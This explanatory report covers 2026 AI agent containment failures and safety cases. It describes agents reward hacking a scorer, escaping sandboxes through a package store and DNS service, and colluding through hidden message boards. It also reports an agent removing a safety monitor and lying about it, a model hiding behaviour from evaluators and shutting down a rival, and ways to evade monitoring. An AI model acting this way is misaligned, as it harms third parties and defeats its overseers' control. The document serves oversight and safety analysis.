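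Developers have also added monitoring, because a sandbox can fail. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that isolation alone can't contain a highly capable model, and it now monitors all use of its most capable models inside the company. In August 2026 it estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored models, though this varied widely between kinds of work. Once someone decides to stop a research job, OpenAI can halt the models' output within 35 seconds. That is fast enough to cut short a long attack, but too slow to stop an agent from sending out a password, which takes far less time.

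## Incidents and containment tests in 2026

In 2026, AI agents at several organisations used or attacked other people's computer systems without permission. Many of these agents were taking tests of hacking ability, which developers run with some safeguards switched off to measure the most a model can do. Some agents escaped a sandbox that people had set up wrongly, while others escaped by finding flaws that nobody knew about. In one case, the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access.

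### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent must write a working attack on a program with a known flaw, then prove that the attack works by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which carried out most of the break-in, was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

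To contain the test, OpenAI isolated each agent in its own container, with no direct internet access and no approved way to contact the others. The agents installed software through an internal package store that could fetch packages from the internet for them. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents left messages for one another in this store, and from 8 July they exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet themselves.

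Once online, the agents found login credentials exposed on public web pages. Between 11 and 13 July they used these, along with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run code on 41 of its servers and download four private code repositories. They also gained administrator-level control of a cluster of its machines. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents got into four other services, which OpenAI did not name. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

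METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack's main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked. The agents had quickly found a way to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not improve their scores.

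Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22 per cent) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed came from this group. The company also found that attempts to probe the environment's limits had become more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that training had then reinforced them. MONA is meant to prevent this kind of reinforcement, but researchers have tried it only on much simpler tasks.

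Some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One paused after reasoning that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI lists agents' tendency to adopt other agents' goals as one of four causes. The other three are reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seem impossible, and unauthorised communication.

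### Eight weeks of warnings

The July attack had precursors in ordinary training. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package store asking other agents to upload it. By 26 May agents had used the store to reach the internet. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access.

A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store to communicate and to reach other parts of the network, but advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 5 July, after the store had crashed under the load, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. The company took the store offline, removed the shared credentials and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July, the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.

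OpenAI explains that the people leading the July response did not know how significant the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. Containment came on 20 July, about eight weeks after the first sighting in late May.

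Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* says that Hugging Face contained the attack, reported it to the police and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems prompted an investigation, which linked that activity to the break-in a day later.

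OpenAI then shut down ExploitGym, cut off outgoing network access from the research containers and removed the package store from them. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the prototype and models derived from it. The security company CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's main findings. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold.

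### The September escape and the pause

The agent that questioned an outside chatbot in September 2026 had the harmless task of identifying the author of a blog post from clues. OpenAI had given it a search tool but no access to the live internet. When the tool returned nothing useful, the agent tried to reach search engines directly and failed, then found the badly configured DNS service. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*, a Spanish-language report, takes these details from an account OpenAI published on 25 September.

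Monitoring software flagged the behaviour in less than 15 minutes, and a person began to review it soon afterwards. But the system for automatically stopping the run failed. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the model kept running for another two and a half hours, until someone stopped it by hand. According to OpenAI, the agent used its limited access to ask questions, not to attack anyone. The same delay would have mattered much more in July, when agents went from gaining initial access at Hugging Face to running their own commands there in only hours.

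Singh, writing for Reuters, dates the escape to 2 September, while Diario TI gives 20 September. The later date is almost certainly right. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, so the pause began on 20 September.

During the pause, OpenAI attacked its own defences, repaired the weaknesses it found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also decided not to resume training the model that had escaped. When it restarted training its other frontier models, they no longer had access to the live internet.

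### Unrestricted access in a British test

In July 2026, AI agents being tested by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against real people or organisations that the test was not supposed to involve. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that staff were measuring how well agents could carry out cyberattacks, so they deliberately allowed open internet access and switched off some safety filters. They ran the evaluation 122 times with seven models, and agents took 19 of these unintended actions across 10 runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

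In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent targeted the maintainer of a software project and tried to get them to accept its code. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI considers this its clearest example of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

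AISI relied on the agents to stay within the task but had not explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do online. Out-Law, a legal news service, lists this among the circumstances described in AISI's technical report. With the network open and the filters off, little except the models' own alignment protected the public. In remarks quoted in Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, AISI acknowledged that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour, though it was still surprised by what the agents did.

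AISI's general monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that AISI contained the incident within about an hour. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluation work could resume.

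### Incidents at Anthropic and on other websites

Anthropic has disclosed that its models breached three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations that the company had misconfigured. The Decoder, citing METR, reports that some of Anthropic's agents escaped sandboxes to cheat on their tasks. Anthropic has since added tests for such behaviour before release.

OpenAI's agents also reportedly hacked an Australian government website and hijacked a German-language one. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* mentions both incidents but doesn't describe the agents' task or the limit that failed, so it is unclear whether the cause was a setup mistake, a sandbox escape or access someone had allowed.

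### Attacks that developers ordered

OpenAI's tests of its own containment are more informative in one respect, because the company chose the agents' targets and watched the attacks. It built isolated copies of parts of its infrastructure and gave teams of agents the code and configuration details. According to Diario TI, the agents' goals included reaching an outside server and crossing internal security boundaries. The agents used OpenAI's strongest models for cybersecurity, and their inside knowledge made the test harder for the defences than most real situations.

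Besides the escapes from virtual machines and the routes through connected services, the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web systems use. The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it created a security hole, but had not released a new version. Anyone using the latest official release was therefore still exposed, and OpenAI could have been vulnerable even with a perfectly configured sandbox.

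In a statement quoted by The Tribune, OpenAI takes some reassurance from the agents having found no easy way to get online that would also have escaped its monitors. There could still be a hidden route that takes a lot of work to find, or an easy route that the monitors would notice. An agent using the easy route could do harm before anyone responded.

Outside testers have found weaknesses in the monitors too. In October, METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. The Indian Express reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

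The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* reports that an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor during OpenAI's internal coding work and then lied about it. The article summarizes other outlets' reporting, so it is weaker evidence than the review. If it is accurate, an agent did in ordinary work the kind of thing the reviewers had shown to be possible.

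### Three causes and their remedies

The September escape is the clearest example of a sandbox set up wrongly. OpenAI intended to block outside connections, but one service's settings allowed them. Engineers can prevent such mistakes by checking the settings against the rule they are supposed to enforce, and a program can do much of this. The formal methods used for action boundaries could also help most here, if the proof covers the configuration as well as the code.

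The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to classify. To escape the sandbox and reach the internet, the agents had to find flaws that neither OpenAI nor the package store's developer knew about. A proof that all traffic passed through the store would not have prevented this, because it would have rested on the assumption that the store worked correctly. But the agents did not need a flaw to communicate with each other, because they could use the store's normal functions in a way that nobody had planned for. OpenAI had given them shared credentials, and METR points out that the store wasn't designed to keep its users apart.

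AISI's network allowed what AISI had configured it to allow, so a stronger sandbox enforcing the same rule would have made no difference. The remedy was to change the rule, but an evaluation without internet access may underestimate what a model could help real attackers do, because they have that access.

### Why the incidents give no failure rate

The failure rate of containment is the number of failures divided by the number of times agents ran under it. Developers publish accounts of serious failures but seldom report how many runs ended without one. Suppose the public knows of 20 escapes in a year. The rate would be one in 50,000 if agents ran a million times that year, or one in 50 million if they ran a billion times.

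The number of failures is also uncertain, because the count depends on how hard people look. After July, OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity and informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions linked to its agents. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. OpenAI and METR had both investigated the Hugging Face case, but Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published by outside researchers in September, uses public evidence to describe behaviour that had not been reported before. For example, the agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face and searched its internal Slack messages for information about their test.

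The July figures alone do not give a reliable rate of sandbox failure. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 700 joined the attack. A few agents discovered the routes and told the others, so one discovery could lead to hundreds of escapes, and the 700 cannot be counted as separate failures. Communication between agents also violates the assumption of independence behind the 3/*n* bound.

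AISI reported that agents misused access they already had in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. This does not measure how often agents escaped. It combines results from seven models, one of which accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, so a different choice of models could have produced a much higher or lower figure.

METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in more depth, preferably by independent researchers. A log would give a more complete count of failures. Companies would also have to publish the number of runs and the number of escape attempts their defences stopped before anyone could calculate a failure rate.

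### Whether the repairs show that layers work

OpenAI uses its red-teaming to find flaws to fix, and also sees it as evidence that its existing protections work. It makes a similar argument about the July incident, in which the agents ran without the safeguards used in its public products. In a test designed after the incident, the software and instructions used for ChatGPT made the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

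These results make it less likely that a released product would behave as the prototype did, but they do not show that the layers around the prototype worked. The safeguards were switched off at the time, and OpenAI tested them on an attack it had already studied. Even a hundredfold reduction may be too small when agents share what they find. If one agent in 20 would otherwise have attacked, the reduced rate is one in 2,000, or about ten attackers among 20,000 agents.

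The September escape gives OpenAI's argument more support, because the monitor noticed the agent quickly and a person eventually stopped it, although the automatic shutdown failed. In July the weak point was the response. OpenAI's staff received alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but evaluations still resumed. Hugging Face's own staff were the first to contain the attack on the company.

Outside checks have settled only part of the dispute. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report on the July incident, although METR states that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also acknowledges that its wish for companies to keep inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR investigated the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's response or planned repairs, so the evidence that those repairs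 work comes mainly from OpenAI's own tests.

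## Safety cases and risk reports in place of proof

A developer that can't prove its model is aligned still has to decide whether to train it, use it or release it. It can justify the decision with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for that use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to other safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal to use safety cases for the most capable AI models, takes "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk. The proposal covers development as well as deployment. A system can cause harm without being deployed, as when a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the break-in at Hugging Face.

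### The parts of a safety case

A *claim* is a statement that somebody could dispute, such as "the agent can't send data outside the project". *Evidence* is what supports a claim, such as a proof, a test result or an expert's review, and the *argument* explains why the evidence supports it. *Assumptions* are conditions the case depends on but takes for granted. The writer usually starts with one broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until each can be supported directly by evidence.

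For the coding agent, the broad claim could be that it won't cause unacceptable harm during three months of work on the project. A short case might look like this, with invented test results:

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The boundary program never makes an unapproved transfer | Machine-checked proof, assuming that the compiler and hardware work | Proved |
| The agent can't get around the boundary | 3,000 attacks by test agents, none successful | Measured |
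| No approved destination lets the agent publish private data | An engineer's review of the list | Judged |
| Reviewers catch serious flaws in the agent's code | They found 190 of 200 planted flaws | Measured |
| The planted flaws are as hard to find as the agent's own | The security team's opinion | Judged |
| The agent has no other way to do serious harm | A meeting to list possible harms | Judged |
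| The remaining risk is acceptable | A manager's decision | Judged |

The measured claims allow some arithmetic. By the 3/*n* rule, the 3,000 failed attacks limit the success rate of similar attacks to about one in 1,000. The reviewers miss 5 per cent of planted flaws. If one change in 1,000 contains a serious flaw and the agent makes 400 changes, the expected number of serious flaws that reach customers is

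400 × 1/1,000 × 0.05 = 0.02

or about one in every 50 such projects. This figure depends on the security team's opinion that the planted flaws are realistic. If reviewers would catch only half of the agent's own flaws, it is ten times higher.

When the company replaces the model, the proof about the boundary still holds, but the other evidence may not. A stronger model might find an escape route that the test agents missed, or write flaws that the reviewers can't detect, so the company has to repeat both tests.

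### Layers that fail together

Developers often count on several layers to prevent the same harm. In the earlier example, three layers that each fail once in 100 cases would fail together once in a million if they were independent, but a stolen password that opens all three once in 1,000 cases raises the joint rate to about one in 1,000. Nearly all of these joint failures come from the password, so the rate would hardly change if developers made every layer ten times more reliable against other faults or added a fourth layer that the same password opens. A fourth layer that the stolen password doesn't affect, and that fails once in 100 cases, would cut the rate to about one in 100,000.

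One highly capable model can have the same effect without any single fault. Suppose 1 per cent of attempts come from a model that beats each layer half the time, and the rest from models that beat each layer one time in 200. Anyone testing a single layer would still measure a failure rate of about one in 100. But the capable model gets past all three layers in one out of eight of its attempts, so all three fail together in about one of every 800 attempts overall.

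Testing each layer separately can't show whether the layers tend to fail together. It takes about 300 tests without a failure to show that one layer fails at most once in 100 cases, but about 3 million such tests of the combined layers to show directly that they all fail together at most once in a million. A developer who claims the one-in-a-million rate after a few hundred tests of each layer is therefore assuming that the layers fail independently.

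Anthropic found that one internal setting had switched off both the filters that block conversations about biological weapons and the log of the filters' alerts, according to Clubic's French news report *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. The log might otherwise have alerted staff to the problem with blocking. The gap lasted eleven months and covered about 133 million exchanges on platforms where some 50,000 contractors rated the models' answers.

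Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check the exchanges. People then reviewed the 62 flagged conversations that did not come from Anthropic staff or deliberate tests, and found no clearly worrying misuse. The company still concluded that other problems of this kind were now more likely to exist, and it raised its rating of chemical and biological weapons risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible".

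Several safeguards could also fail together if they depend on what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI notes that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down an intention to cheat. If training led a model to leave out such intentions, the alignment tests and monitors that rely on its reasoning could both fail. A launch deadline could also weaken several layers at once by shortening both the alignment tests and the search for holes in the sandbox.

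### OpenAI's guidelines for training

After its models' escapes in 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines for what a safety case should contain cover alignment training, containment and monitoring.

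For alignment training, OpenAI wants agents and people to find and repair tasks that reward cheating. Developers should also adjust their graders to penalise models that try to exploit the test environment. The Indian Express reports that developers should track how often models recognise tests and set blocking thresholds for that rate. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's chain of thought, because training against it could teach the model to evade monitoring.

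Containment includes securing both the sandbox and the research infrastructure that hosts it. Developers should analyse whether it is safe to attack these systems with versions of the model from the training run, and then do so repeatedly. They should keep agents' records in write-once storage so that nobody, including an agent, can alter them.

A monitor should have high recall, meaning it misses few of the misaligned actions it looks for. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, adds that each priority alert needs a response deadline, and the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges the alert in time. The pause protects against an alert that nobody sees, but it wouldn't necessarily have stopped the agents that later attacked Hugging Face, because staff investigated the alert of 27 June and advised that the run could continue.

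OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from that incident. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the original incident, the agents didn't breach Hugging Face until more than 30 hours after that point. This is useful evidence that the monitor can detect such an attack early, but it comes from one attack that OpenAI had already studied.

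The guidelines also include procedures for the parts of a case that depend on judgement. A team member who didn't write the case prepares a *dissent report*, identifying gaps and independently estimating the risk, and the training team has to respond. A head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If a new security flaw or other discovery could invalidate the case, the company should be ready to pause all affected runs immediately.

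OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By November, it was describing them as a process it had introduced.

It also signed agreements that month with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo will send a team of six for four months to examine four claims about *subversion*, in which a model covertly works against its developers:

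- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Demanding tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about detection. If a model could subvert its developers without leaving readable reasoning, a lack of recorded incidents might mean only that nobody noticed them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its published findings, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

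### How Anthropic reaches a rating of "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much the same structure as a safety case. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The section on misalignment makes eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely.
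4. The expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that depends on context is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. Anthropic has considered the possible threats well enough.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

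Anthropic is least confident in its safeguards against a model with pervasive, undiscovered misalignment, so its low risk rating depends heavily on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, how it trained these particular models, and its alignment assessment.

Anthropic concludes that severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" when it takes these together, but only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" from each one alone. Combining them is reasonable if they can be wrong independently, just as layers add protection only if they can fail independently. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, which would weaken its assessment of the new models and could also mean that it judged earlier models too favourably.

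Suppose, for illustration, that the other evidence leaves a 20 per cent chance that a model is severely misaligned, and that an aligned model always passes the assessment. If the assessment catches 90 per cent of severely misaligned models, a pass lowers the chance to about 2.4 per cent. If it catches only half because models recognise the tests, a pass lowers the chance to about 11 per cent.

Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in February but has since raised the rating to "low", according to ITmedia's Japanese news report *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. The company raised it partly because of how models behaved in tests designed to provoke dangerous tendencies. In a test where several Claude agents competed for resources, Mythos 5 shut down a rival. It also hid some of its undesirable behaviour from the evaluation.

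Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, says the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "remains" low and refers to the August report for the reasoning. Much of that reasoning concerns Mythos 5 and Model 2, so it supports the rating of Opus 5.5 only if the newer model resembles them in the ways relevant to that risk.

### What outside reviewers checked

Three METR staff reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could therefore check whether the argument was coherent, but had no independent access to the evidence behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions,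 and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions during the publication process.

METR had much more access when it examined a different risk, that AI might greatly accelerate AI research. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also summarises METR as questioning the report's methodology but affirming that risk is low.

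METR tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days before its release. This evaluation also concerned AI research, and METR states that it did not assess whether the model had particular alignment properties. The system card describes external testing as consistent with Anthropic's finding on AI research, but that agreement doesn't support the "low" rating for misalignment.

Anthropic also asked an instance of Claude Mythos 5 to review the misalignment section and gave it access to internal messages, confidential documents and source code. According to Clubic, the model finished in 24 minutes and judged the section honest and broadly faithful to what Anthropic believed. It criticised one passage as too reassuring because a mechanism for excluding certain data had repeatedly failed. People can check that criticism against the company's records. The model's general approval is much weaker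 evidence, because a misaligned Mythos 5 would have a reason to approve a report that called it safe.

### How much confidence a safety case can support

Doubt about the argument limits how small a risk anyone can claim. Suppose a case concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is at most one in a million, and its reviewers are 99 per cent sure that the case is sound. If it is unsound, it sets no limit on the risk. The most they can conclude is that the chance is no higher than

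0.99 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 1 per cent

Perhaps the reviewers have other reasons to believe that the chance would be only one in 100 even if the case were unsound. The total is then about one in 10,000, still a hundred times the case's figure of one in a million. More tests to support that figure wouldn't help much. The reviewers would need to reduce their doubt about the argument itself, for example by finding out whether its layers share a weakness.

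When the evidence can't support a very small probability, that is a reason to prefer verbal ratings like Anthropic's. But a word such as "low" is harder to test than a number, and two reviewers can agree that a risk is "low" while having quite different probabilities in mind.

### The comparison with aviation and nuclear power

OpenAI says rigorous safety cases are hard to write because of the "emergent complexity" of AI models at each new level of capability. Aircraft engineers can estimate how often a part fails from the records of many identical parts, and they often know how it wears out. AI developers replace their models within months, and a new model may fail in new ways, as OpenAI found with its long-running model. Some AI agents have also searched for ways past the checks on them, which aircraft parts don't do.

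David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he left the company, thinks AI developers should follow the example of nuclear plants and busy airports more closely. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that he thinks AI companies lack the necessary redundancy and careful planning. His argument doesn't require precise failure rates, so it is compatible with OpenAI's caveat. But redundancy doesn't protect against failures with a shared cause, even in the nuclear industry. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, a single tsunami disabled almost all of the plant's emergency generators.

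In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks it would be a large improvement if OpenAI fully followed its guidelines, but he doubts that following all of them would be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of risks. The coding agent's safety case has the same weakness, because people in a meeting can list many ways for the agent to do harm, but nobody can measure how many they missed.

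OpenAI nevertheless wants safety arguments to have a larger role. Its *People must remain in control of the future* proposes requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass successive capability thresholds. The company acknowledges that applying such standards will always take some judgement, so developers and regulators could still disagree about whether a particular safety case is good enough.

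Better records would leave less to judgement. Mowshowitz suggests counting every attempt at misaligned behaviour as an incident, even if a safeguard prevents it or the model abandons it. If a sandbox stops 99 out of 100 escape attempts, a developer that records every attempt has 100 events to study instead of the single successful escape. The developer could also check whether attempts that got past one safeguard were unusually likely to get past the next.
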